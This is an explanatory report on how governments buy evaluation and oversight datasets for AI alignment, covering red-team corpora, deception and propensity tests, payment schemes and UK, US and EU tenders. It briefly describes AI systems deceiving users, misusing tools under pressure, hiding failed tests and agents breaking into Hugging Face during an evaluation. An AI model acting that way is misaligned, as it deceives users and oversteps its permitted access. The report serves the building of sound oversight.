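# Public Procurement of Datasets for AI Alignment Evaluation and Oversight

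## The datasets and four ways to pay for them

Public procurement of datasets for AI alignment evaluation and oversight is the purchase by governments of the test questions, attack records and human judgements that people use to measure and supervise advanced AI systems. Alignment is, roughly, how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. A government needs these datasets to test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, or whether it misleads the people who use it. Often nobody sells them ready-made, because one expert has to write the material and another has to check it.

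Britain, the United States and the European Union each have one main public buyer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests the most advanced models for the British government. In 2026 it evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests models for the American government and has looked for contractors to build test datasets, according to Washington Technology's *NIST seeks contractors to build AI testing datasets for security and safety*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's page now calls the centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards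 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of its published work still carries the name CAISI. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models, has put safety evaluation work out to tender.

### Three kinds of data

An evaluation dataset is a set of questions or tasks, with answers or scoring rules, that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For example, Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of 2,500 very hard academic questions. One question is how many paired tendons are supported by the small, paired oval bone in the tendon sheet of a hummingbird's tail muscle. The model has to reply with a number, which is marked correct only if it matches the stored answer.

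Few people could write that question, and someone else has to confirm the answer. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to the exam, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). About 13,000 of their questions were too hard for the AI models of the time and went through two rounds of review by people with graduate degrees. The public set has 2,500 questions, so even allowing for a further private set, the reviewers read several questions for each one accepted.

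Tasks for AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) take even more work, because the task writer has to build a small environment for the agent to act in. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, list what AISI wants before it accepts such a task: fully automatic scoring, tests of the task's code, and evidence that a person or a leading model can finish at least one version of it. They also urge task writers to ask a practitioner how the job is done, since experts tend to have tools that make a seemingly hard task easy.

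A human baseline measures how well or how fast people do the same task as a model. Without one, the model's score is hard to interpret. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR drew on recordings of about 460 attempts by professionals but could use only 286. The others had failed, had problems such as forbidden AI help, or belonged to tasks outside the study. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculated in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that one baseline for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. This assumes a good programmer can take a month off from other work to do it.

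A red-team corpus is a collection of recorded attempts to make a model break its rules, with the outcome of each. For example, a chemist might pose as a beginner who wants help with something the model should refuse. She asks outright and the model refuses. She tries again, first as a student with homework and then as a safety inspector, and on the fourth message the model gives a partial answer. The record includes her goal, every message, the model version, and her judgment of how much the answer would have helped a beginner. The buyer needs a chemist to make that judgment. Some companies automate their red-teaming, but human experts often do it, according to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

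Expert red-teaming is expensive, so testers have to use it sparingly. In AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, expert red-teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests do, and testers usually try each scenario only once. Storing the results securely also costs money, because attackers could use a file of successful attacks. AISI limits access to named groups of staff, gives companies and tests code names, and regularly hires or assigns people to try to break into its own systems.

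Preference data records which of two or more model answers people judged better. In a typical item, someone asks for help with a letter from the tax office and gets two answers, one short and correct, the other warmer and longer but wrong about the deadline. A rater picks one, and the dataset stores the question, both answers and the choice. Arena, a public site mentioned in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), uses such preferences to rank models. Ordinary users can supply many of them cheaply, but they cost more when the rater has to know tax law to spot the wrong deadline, and more still if a second rater has to confirm it.

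Such judgements form one type of oversight dataset, a collection of expert judgements or human preferences used to train or check the people and systems that supervise AI models. AISI, for example, uses AI graders to mark open-ended answers against rubrics written by specialists, and calibrates the graders with scores from human experts. If the experts' scores are poor, the automated grading will be poor too.

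### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Alignment tests also have a difficulty of their own. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) distinguish a model's capabilities, which are the things it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, which are its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to talk someone through making a bioweapon and still decline to do it. Alignment tests are mostly meant to measure propensities.

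Unlike the hummingbird question, a test of conduct has no ready-made answer key, so somebody has to write down what good and bad behaviour would look like and then judge what the model did. Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 scenarios this way in *Pressure Reveals Character*. In one, the model points out a flaw in a user's business plan, and the user replies that he has been through a start-up accelerator. The model passes if it sticks to its criticism and fails if it backs down because of the credential.

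Petrova and Burden then asked five people to score each of 50 such conversations from 1 to 5. The raters nearly agreed on the failures, where their scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, but differed more on borderline cases, where it was 1.01. An AI judge mostly gave similar scores. But when the judge and the raters had to mark which failure had occurred, their overlap was only 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. Petrova and Burden work at Prolific, which supplies human raters, though it's hard to see how that would produce disagreement only in the borderline cases.

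Deception is harder still. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring something about. They argue that nobody can label it without making claims about what the model believes and wants. One of their examples comes from MASK, a test of honesty, in which the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would mark that as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought there was a President to deceive. It may have been writing fiction, as asked.

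A tester can learn more by changing one detail at a time, such as what the listener already knows, and seeing whether the false statement goes away. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a similar request from inside AISI, calling for control conditions in research on scheming AI. They compare this research with the 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes using language, where researchers relied on striking anecdotes and ran few controls. A buyer who wants one good deception task therefore has to pay for two or three tasks, and for somebody to check the comparison between them.

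*PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether agents under pressure will use tools they shouldn't. Changing the tools' names was enough to raise the misuse rate of OpenAI's o4-mini, now an old model, from 15.8% to 59.3%. The measured rate therefore depends on the test's wording as well as on the model, and a different choice of names may lead to a different verdict on the same system.

Two methods are cheaper. The first is to ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object that a questionnaire gives the model a tidy paragraph and a few options, while a working agent has to piece the situation together from emails, chat messages and files, and can act on it directly. They call their evidence preliminary, and whether answers predict actions is still an open empirical question. The second is to have AI write the items. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity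 Measurement*, used GPT-4o to generate 8,376 items, each with a stored label for the range of tendencies at which a given option is the right choice. A second model, GPT-5.1, labelled the items without seeing those ranges. It gave exactly the same range for 30.5% of them and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%. That agreement is decent for a first draft, and newer models may well do better, but a buyer would still want people to check the items where the labels differ.

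### Four ways to pay

The four payment methods differ in when payment occurs, who bears the loss if the work fails, and who chooses the supplier.

In a direct contract, a public buyer agrees to pay a chosen supplier to deliver specified work. An open call invites people to propose projects, and the buyer funds the best proposals before the work is done. A prize is a pre-announced payment for the best results in a competition or for the first to reach a target, while a bounty is a payment for each piece of work that meets published criteria. An advance purchase commitment, which economists call an advance market commitment, is a binding promise to buy any future product that meets a specification, or to top up its price.

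| | When the money moves | Who bears the risk of failure | Who chooses the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | In stages, or on delivery | Both sides, as the contract divides it | The buyer, before work starts |
| Open call | Mostly before the work | Mostly the buyer | The buyer, from the proposals it receives |
| Prize or bounty | After the results are in | The entrants | Nobody beforehand; entrants put themselves forward |
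| Advance purchase commitment | When a product meets the specification and sells | Suppliers if they can't deliver; the buyer if the specification was wrong | Nobody beforehand; anyone who qualifies may sell |

Economists also distinguish push funding, which pays for effort before results exist, from pull funding, which pays only for results. Open calls are push funding, while prizes, bounties and advance commitments are pull funding. A direct contract can be either, depending on how much of the price the supplier gets before it delivers.

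Suppose a public body wants 500 expert-written tasks on deception by AI agents. In each task, an agent working in a simulated office comes across something awkward and has to report to its manager, and a scoring rule determines whether the report was deceptive. AISI expected to pay £3,000 to £15,000 per task in a bounty programme it opened in 2024. At those rates, the set would cost between £1.5 million and £7.5 million. This example assumes £9,000 per task, or £4.5 million in all. The other figures below are invented.

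With a direct contract, the body writes a specification, invites bids and hires one firm. It pays £500,000 on signing and £800,000 for each of five batches of 100 tasks, once the batch passes an acceptance test. The test might require two outside experts, working separately, to agree with the scoring on nine out of ten sampled tasks. If a batch fails, the firm repairs it at its own expense. But if all five pass and the body later finds that most models treat the office as fiction, it has already paid £4.5 million for tasks that mostly test role play.

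Suppose the body runs an open call. It announces the topic, reads 60 proposals and gives nine teams £500,000 each. One team plans to study negotiation, and another plans to study coding agents that hide failed tests. Two of the nine find that their set-up doesn't work and hand in a report instead of tasks. The body doesn't get back the money it gave them, and it ends up with perhaps 390 tasks in seven different designs, some of which it would never have thought to specify.

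A bounty would offer £9,000 for each task that meets the published criteria, up to 500 tasks. If 1,400 were submitted, the body's staff would have to assess them all, but the body would pay for only 500, and the people who wrote the other 900 would get nothing for their time. A prize would work the same way but with fewer winners, for instance £1 million for the best set of 50 tasks and smaller sums for the runners-up, so the body couldn't count on getting 500 usable tasks.

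Under an advance purchase commitment, the body signs a promise to buy any task that meets the specification for £9,000 over the next three years, up to 500 tasks. This is similar to the bounty, and the two overlap, but a supplier can rely on the commitment more. The sponsor of a bounty can usually close it early or change the criteria, whereas a firm with an enforceable commitment can hire experts and borrow against future sales. The body could instead pay only a top-up, adding £4,000 for each task the firm sells to other evaluators at £5,000. If nobody delivers, the body keeps its money but has no tests. It must still buy qualifying tasks delivered in the third year, even if agents by then deceive people in ways the specification doesn't cover.

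Real programmes mix these forms. AISI's bounty gave applicants who passed the first stage £2,000 for computing costs before they had built anything, which added a small amount of push funding to a pull scheme. A buyer could also use an open call to find out which designs work, then contract for more of the best one.

Four problems can spoil a dataset, however the body pays for it. Contamination means that test items or their answers are in a model's training data or within the model's reach during the test. It is one reason to keep a held-out set, which is a set of test items kept secret so that nobody can train models on them. Saturation means that leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them. This happened to the older exam MMLU, where Lee puts every leading model since 2024 between 88% and 93%. Benchmark gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the quality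 the test is meant to measure. Capture means that the evaluated companies influence what the tests cover, who runs them or what the public hears. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the companies they evaluate.

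## Whether governments should pay for evaluation data

The main argument for public money is that a well-made test is a public good. Once a model's score is published, a regulator, a hospital and a rival company can all use it without having paid for the questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) puts this argument into equations, which also show why a test needs new questions as AI improves.

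### How a test loses its value

Esposito and Zhang start with a single test item. Its discriminating power, d, is how well it separates the leading AI models from one another:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the item has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ peaks when θ equals c and falls on both sides, because an item that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help distinguish between them.

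The validity of the whole benchmark, B, is a weighted sum over its items:

B = ω₁d₁ + ω₂d₂ + … + ωₙdₙ

Each ω is the weight the benchmark gives an item. A model's score is its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random noise divided by B, so halving B doubles the noise in the score.

Suppose a test has 100 items: 40 at difficulty level 3, 30 at level 4, 20 at level 5 and 10 at level 6. Each has a weight of 1, and none has leaked. Let φ be 1 when an item matches the level of the leading models, 0.5 when it is one level off, and 0 beyond that. Suppose also that the noise in a score starts at 2 points.

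| Level of the leading models | From level-3 items | From level-4 items | From level-5 items | From level-6 items | Validity B | Noise in a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 2 points |
| 5 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 | 3 points |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 6 points |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 24 points |

If two models are really five points apart and the noise follows a bell curve, the test ranks them correctly about 96% of the time in the first row, 72% in the third and 56% in the last, which is barely better than chance. Leaks make this worse. If the level-6 items were half compromised (z = 0.5) by the time the models reached level 6, B would be 15 instead of 20.

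On a real saturated test, the scores bunch together near the top rather than swinging about like this, and the small gaps between them come largely from luck and mislabelled questions. But the scores are about as unhelpful for working out which of two models is better.

To get B back to 60 when the models are at level 6, the owner needs 40 new items at that level, and those will lose half their value when the models reach level 7. So a test needs upkeep for as long as models keep improving, and a one-off grant won't pay for that.

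### Why private producers spend too little

A private producer keeps improving its test until another pound of spending brings in less than a pound. Esposito and Zhang use α for the share of the test's social value that the producer can collect, and assume that α is below 1. If £100,000 of new test items would be worth £300,000 in total to the people who rely on the scores, and α is 0.2, the producer would get back £60,000. It therefore wouldn't buy the items, even though society would gain £200,000 after costs.

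Nobody knows how large α is, which Esposito and Zhang list as an open question. It may be higher than the term "public good" suggests, because the owner of a secret test can charge companies to take it. But the owner's customers are then the companies being tested, and the owner still can't charge the bystanders whom a deceptive model might harm. α is probably lower for alignment tests than for coding tests, since many software firms would pay to know which model writes the best code.

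Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few experts can write the hardest ones. Their evidence comes from micro1, which supplies expert labour for AI training and evaluation and so has a commercial interest in such experts being seen as scarce. The underlying wage study, still in preparation in May 2026, covers more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

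This is decent evidence that harder work costs more per hour, but not that the cost rises faster as the work gets harder. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter gives only two points, and a straight line fits any two points. The premiums are 35 to 50% for the upper quarter and almost nothing for routine work, which is weak evidence of a curve. But task difficulty has no natural unit, so a different scale could straighten the curve or bend it further.

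Hours probably affect the cost of a task more than wages do. A wage premium of 28 points adds roughly a quarter to the hourly bill, while moving from a one-hour task to a 160-hour one multiplies the bill by 160. So costs may well accelerate for long agent tasks, but because of the added hours rather than higher wages.

The case for outside funding requires only that α be below 1, so it holds even if the cost assumption is wrong. The cost assumption affects how quickly the budget has to grow. The argument also doesn't show that the outside money must come from taxpayers. Esposito and Zhang mention coordinated industry funding as an alternative, and a levy on AI companies would be another. They prefer publicly funded institutes that are independent of the companies, keep live questions secret, and publish everything about how they write and retire questions.

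### Two plans for spending the money

In *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, Krier and Wang propose a US government office named TELOS (Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science) that would commission tests from outside teams. Its programme managers would identify a need and issue a tender, and once a team had built the test, the office would endorse it and host a public leaderboard. TELOS would also accept unsolicited proposals and support good existing benchmarks.

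The pilot would last 12 months, with about ten programme managers inside an agency such as NIST. Five priorities would be chosen at workshops in the first three months. The pilot would cost $50 million, with $5 million for each of the five evaluations and $25 million for staff, workshops and outside experts. That $25 million is a lot of overhead, though some of it would pay for working out what to test.

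Krier and Wang justify the $5 million partly with TheAgentCompany, a benchmark for AI agents that took 3,000 person-hours, which they estimate at nearly $1 million of labour. That is over $300 an hour, several times the $50 minimum that METR pays its programmers, so the estimate looks high. Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool, plus other costs. So for $5 million, TELOS should get something considerably larger than either, or several years of upkeep, which a 12-month pilot doesn't provide for.

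The TELOS proposal gives three reasons for government involvement. Companies neglect problems with no easy return, civil servants know things about power grids and supply chains that AI researchers don't, and an official endorsement attracts attention. In the proposal's worked example, TELOS would fund a large anonymised dataset of past clinical trials, then test whether AI can predict from early data which drugs will succeed in the final phase.

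A bolder proposal, published in April 2026, is aimed at middle powers such as France, Canada, India and Japan. Its premise is that a billion dollars is too little to buy a national AI model as good as the leading American ones, but a few million is enough to buy a test on which American companies want to score well. The government would then require a good score from companies that sell in its market.

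In the French version, the national health authority pays clinicians to write 3,000 questions on diagnosis, French guidelines and French drug names, keeps them secret and refreshes them every year. Any AI system that helps doctors make clinical decisions in France must reach a minimum score, and the national insurer won't reimburse diagnoses made with untested software. The test might cost $10–20 million to build and $2–3 million a year to maintain. American companies that want the French market would then spend far more than that on improving their systems' performance on French medicine. A company might instead skip a small country, so the threat of exclusion works best in large markets that are already regulated.

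Both plans are mainly about steering what AI can do, and on that subject the logic is good. If a company trains its model on French drug names in order to pass, the model ends up knowing French drug names. (The April proposal even counts saturation as success.)

A model trained for a deception test may have become more honest or may have learned what such tests look like, and its score would be the same either way. Tests of dangerous abilities pose a different problem, since developers shouldn't compete on a public leaderboard for advice on nerve agents.

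TELOS would judge its pilot by whether leading AI companies adopt the tests and whether scores start to rise. Those are poor measures for an alignment test. Better measures would be whether the test found something the companies' own tests had missed, and whether anyone delayed or changed a release because of it.

Other parts of the plans do apply to AI evaluation. A small office that commissions work from specialists suits deception tests as well as clinical trials, and governments know more about weapons than most AI researchers do. Market access could give companies a reason to let outsiders test their models, although a pass mark also gives them more reason to game the test.

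Alignment tests are a better purchase for a large buyer, or for several governments together, than for one middle power. A French medical test mostly helps French patients, so France has a reason to fund it. A good deception test helps people everywhere, so a government that funds one alone pays the whole cost and gets a fraction of the benefit, like the private producer with a low α.

### Independence from the state

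Jensen and Reynolds (2025) want benchmarking to be free of both government and industry interests. In *Democratic AI Benchmarking*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, they borrow Alexis de Tocqueville's idea that voluntary associations protect a democracy from its most powerful members.

Jensen and Reynolds's concern about governments deserves as much attention as their more familiar concern about companies. An agency that has put an AI system into its benefits offices or command centres doesn't want to find out that the system is unreliable. They point out that under US budget office guidance, the "independent" reviewer of a high-impact AI system can come from inside the same agency. If that agency also pays for the tests, it can avoid bad results by not commissioning the tests that would produce them, without falsifying anything. Jensen and Reynolds would rather have universities,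 think tanks and local groups write the tests and charitable foundations fund them, much as the Rockefeller Foundation once supported molecular biology.

Jensen and Reynolds object to government control, but they accept government funding. They ask legislators to fund the think tanks, universities and community organisations that would do this work. In a follow-up, CSIS's *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, Reynolds asks the Trump administration to set up funding for benchmarking, as long as the work is "as bottom up driven as possible".

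Complete independence from industry is also hard to arrange. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* from CSIS, a think tank, tests how language models handle international crises and involved evaluation experts from Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers. In *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, CSIS invites partners from industry and government to help build defence benchmarks. This is probably sensible, because these partners have expertise that a university may lack.

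The objection is strongest when the government uses the system being tested. A defence ministry, for example, shouldn't be the only body that commissions tests of its own targeting software. The objection is weaker for tests of deception in general-purpose models, where the government is one user among many, though it may still be reluctant to embarrass a domestic company it favours. A government buyer can address much of this concern by letting outside experts choose the topics and giving suppliers the right to publish their results without its approval.

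### Companies and foundations already pay

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam without a government commissioning it. Krier and Wang themselves write that "only a few committed individuals are needed to launch influential benchmarks". If that's so, a $50 million office looks unnecessary, and it might even do harm by giving companies and foundations an excuse to stop paying for benchmarks.

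The remark is true of benchmarks made of hard questions that academics will write for a modest prize and a share of the credit, and that a computer can mark. It's much harder to get a chemist to spend weeks attacking a model, or a programmer to spend a month on a human baseline, for the same reward. Launching a test is also cheaper and more rewarding than replacing its questions in the fourth year, when the researchers who built it have moved on.

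Companies pay for expensive tests of their own models, but Krier and Wang note that these firms may have little incentive to share the tests, and company funding raises the question of influence over the results. Some needs also have no obvious private sponsor. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the US Defense Department make benchmarking a regular part of how it tests AI, and it's hard to see why a foundation should pay for that.

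Public funding could still displace private money, and no one seems to have measured this effect for AI tests. A public buyer should at least find out what others are funding before it issues a tender. IFP, the think tank that published the TELOS proposal, also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and an agency with that budget could easily duplicate a test that a foundation was about to fund for much less.

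### Tests that AI writes

AI can now write the tests, which is the objection that could change the budget most. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool from Anthropic that automates most of the process. A researcher describes a behaviour, such as going along with a user's delusions. One AI agent works out what the behaviour would look like, another invents scenarios, and a third plays the user and simulates any software while the model under test responds. A judge model then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues built tests of four behaviours this way and ran them on 16 models. The tests took only a few days to design and generate, which makes them much cheaper than tasks written by experts.

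They also tested Bloom on ten models that had been given hidden instructions to behave oddly, and it distinguished nine of them from the unaltered versions. The tenth was instructed to promote itself, but the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. On 40 conversations that people had rated by hand, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. These are good results, although a model following an instruction to be odd is probably easier to catch than one that learned a bad behavior in training.

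People may also be bad at thinking up the right tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the behaviours involved. The researchers reproduced those behaviours by hand, but this took a great deal of labour and worked only because they knew what to look for. An expert-written dataset commissioned in 2025 would probably have missed these behaviours too.

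AI-written scenarios can look fine to human readers. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people reviewed 160 of 960 automatically generated safety scenarios and agreed on whether a scenario passed in 147 cases. They flagged problems in only 13, mostly unclear roles or the wrong risk label. However, the sample wasn't random, because it consisted of the first ten scenarios in each category after filtering.

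A question that looks plausible may still measure little. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had AI models write 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and social reasoning, and discarded about 11% of them as broken. The models that wrote the most broken questions also tended to write questions that were worst at distinguishing between other models. Many of the question sets that looked hard were hard because their questions were ambiguous or their answer keys were wrong. In the equations above, they seemed to have a high θ but had a low d. Skill at answering questions correlated only weakly with skill at writing them (about 0.37). Most of the question writers were small models such as GPT-5 mini, so today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes.

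In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 16 hours and the scores of seven models on an expensive coding benchmark, and asked for about 50 cheap tasks that would rank models in the same order. They then tried each new test on those seven models and three others. The tests ranked pairs of models correctly 41% to 69% of the time, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Five of the ten tests did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Six of the ten also shrank the differences between models to less than half their real size. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such tests are "far from being reliable substitutes" for the expensive ones.

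That result is discouraging, but it's about coding, and a human test writer would also struggle to rank ten strong models with 50 short tasks. A buyer of alignment tests usually wants to answer a simpler question, such as whether a model ever hides a failed result from its manager. For that purpose, one convincing scenario can be more useful than an accurate ranking.

The scenario has to be convincing, and automatic tests are weakest at this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) explains that an AI inventing a whole office from nothing tends to leave contrived details and inconsistencies, from which the model can infer that it is being tested. It proposes starting from a real, harmless coding session and having the AI tester take over partway through. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) instead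 has the AI tester draft and criticise each message several times before sending it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model under test, this raised the share of realism comparisons that the automatic test won from 10% to 26%. That is a real gain for some extra computing, but the test still lost most comparisons.

Nearly all of this work depends on something that people made first. Gupta and colleagues needed hand-rated conversations to check their judge, Zhu and colleagues needed the expensive benchmarks, and the continuation audits needed real coding sessions. Even the difficulty of a question is hard for AI to guess. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), a study of items from a large reading and writing test, GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for the people who took it. (For a test of AI models, a buyer can get round this by running the question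 on several models and counting the failures.)

So automation mainly changes what a government should buy, rather than removing the need to buy. For the 500 tasks on deception in a simulated office, the public body could have AI draft 5,000 scenarios and pay experts to play through them, label them and throw out the bad ones. At two hours per scenario and £100 an hour, the checking would cost £1 million, against the £4.5 million assumed earlier for writing the tasks from scratch. This assumes that at least one draft in ten is good enough to keep, and that those kept aren't 500 versions of the same few situations. Gupta and colleagues give some reason to doubt the second assumption. When they changed which AI acted out the scenarios, the results shifted substantially, and GPT-5 barely brought out one odd trait that other models had exposed easily. A careful buyer would therefore get drafts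 from several companies' models and set aside some money for experts to write situations that those models did not produce.

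## The case for direct contracts

A public body that wants 500 deception tasks, built to its own design and hidden from AI developers, can hire a firm to write them. Compared with a bounty or an open call, a direct contract gives the body more control over who sees the tasks, what they measure and who maintains them.

Secrecy is probably the biggest advantage. In a bounty, people whose tasks the body rejects still have copies, which they may post online or sell to an AI company. A contractor can restrict the work to a dozen named people who have signed confidentiality agreements. Stotles' *WP 2 Private Capture the Flag Evaluations* records AISI's £545,000 contract with the research organisation Rethink Priorities to build private capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*,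 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry AISI belongs to, describes a £298,630 survey that AISI commissioned of the safeguards on closed AI systems and how attackers might get round them. A public competition would be an odd way to gather that information.

Security clearance matters most for datasets about weapons. A bounty for chemical weapons data would invite strangers to write down what they know about nerve agents, along with the correct answers. A contractor's staff can go through vetting first, and the government can then show them classified material about what real attackers have tried.

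A test needs regular new questions, and the people who wrote the first batch know which ideas failed and why. A contract can keep them working on the test for years, whereas a prize winner may have returned to other work by the time new questions are needed.

A direct contract also lets the buyer decide what the supplier makes. The buyer can order the dull parts of a dataset that few would enter a competition to produce, such as human baselines or a second version of each task with one detail changed. But this control is only useful if the buyer knows what it wants, so direct contracts suit a buyer like AISI, which has its own researchers, better than a ministry that has none.

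### From market research to a finished dataset

Buying often starts with market research. In September 2025, Washington Technology reported that NIST had asked companies what test data they could supply to CAISI on subjects including cyber, chemical and biological security, criminal misuse, software engineering, AI research and tasks for agents. NIST also asked for the size and format of each dataset, and whether companies could translate between any two of 19 languages. Replies were due by 10 October. A notice like this doesn't commit the agency to buying anything, but the agency may learn from the replies that someone already sells the data.

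DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) invited bids in August 2024 for £950,000 of work on chemistry and biology tests. It specified that the supplier would write questions and marking rubrics, provide experts to set human baselines and grade answers, and support studies of how much AI helps people do biology. The contract would last 12 months, with six more if both sides agreed. DSIT also accepted variants, which are bids that propose a different way of meeting the need, a sensible precaution when the buyer isn't sure of its own design.

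A buyer can divide a large tender into lots, which firms can bid for separately. DSIT did not divide this one. For the 500 deception tasks, it might be worth having one lot for writing the tasks and another for checking them, so that no firm checks its own work.

The weights given to quality and price can decide who wins a contract. When AISI chose a partner for research on hacking and autonomous AI in 2025, it weighted quality at 70, price at 20 and social value (wider benefits, such as training and local jobs) at 10. Suppose one firm scores 80 out of 100 for quality and bids £4 million, while another scores 70 and bids £3 million. Under a common formula, the lowest bid gets all 20 price points and the others get proportionally fewer. If the firms tie on social value, the first firm wins by 71 points to 69, before social value points are added. If quality counted for 50 and price for 40,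 the second firm would win by 75 to 70.

Bidders for the chemistry and biology work had a month to apply, until 13 September 2024. Three firms did, and DSIT signed with the consultancy Deloitte on 10 February 2025, according to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). The firms had promised to keep their bids open for only three months, so by February they were probably free to withdraw. DSIT listed price as the sole award criterion in the 2025 notice, though it had told bidders that other criteria would count too. It may just have taken a shortcut in filling out the form.

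The supplier then delivers the work, and the buyer pays for each batch that passes the acceptance test.

The contract should also settle who owns the questions. If the supplier keeps the rights, it might sell the same questions to an AI developer. If the government takes all the rights, the supplier will charge more because it can't reuse the questions. SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that assesses biological threats, has agreed to adapt established tests for the European Commission, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write custom ones to fill the gaps. The Commission needs only a licence for the established tests, but it should own the custom ones outright and forbid SecureBio to show them to anyone else.

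### The European Commission's six lots

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office monitor the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models. The Commission can also ask a company to reduce a risk, or restrict a model's availability. The Commission sought contractors to help with this work in its tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (reference EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032). A company whose model faces restrictions will probably challenge the test behind the decision, so the Commission has good reason to want control over how contractors build it.

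Five of the six lots each cover one type of risk and involve similar tasks. The contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to work out how harm could happen and what level of risk would be too high. For biology, they might focus on a graduate with no laboratory experience, and on how many steps of a procedure a model could help that person complete. The contractor then develops new tests that are private to the Commission and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure and a report template for risk assessments, gives regular briefings on new models and incidents, and does red-teaming or other complex studies on request. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

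*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the budget for each lot. The table adds the contractors that have announced their part in the work.

| Lot | What the tests cover | Budget | Announced contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Help with making or using weapons | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
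| 2. Cyber offence | Creating or scaling up attacks, finding security holes | €2 million | Not identified |
| 3. Loss of control | Models that are deceptive, too autonomous or hard to control | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | Persuasion and deceptive advice | €1.2 million | Lead not identified; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Discrimination, threats to free speech and health | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with partners |
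| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Software to test agents in browsers and operating systems | €1.08 million | Not identified |

These budgets add up to €9.08 million, the total given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, which reported the plan in spring 2025. When the European Commission published the call on 10 July, it estimated €9.33 million, and the reason for the extra €250,000 is unclear. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025). Bids were due by 25 August, so firms had about six and a half weeks, during the European summer holidays, to form a consortium and write a proposal.

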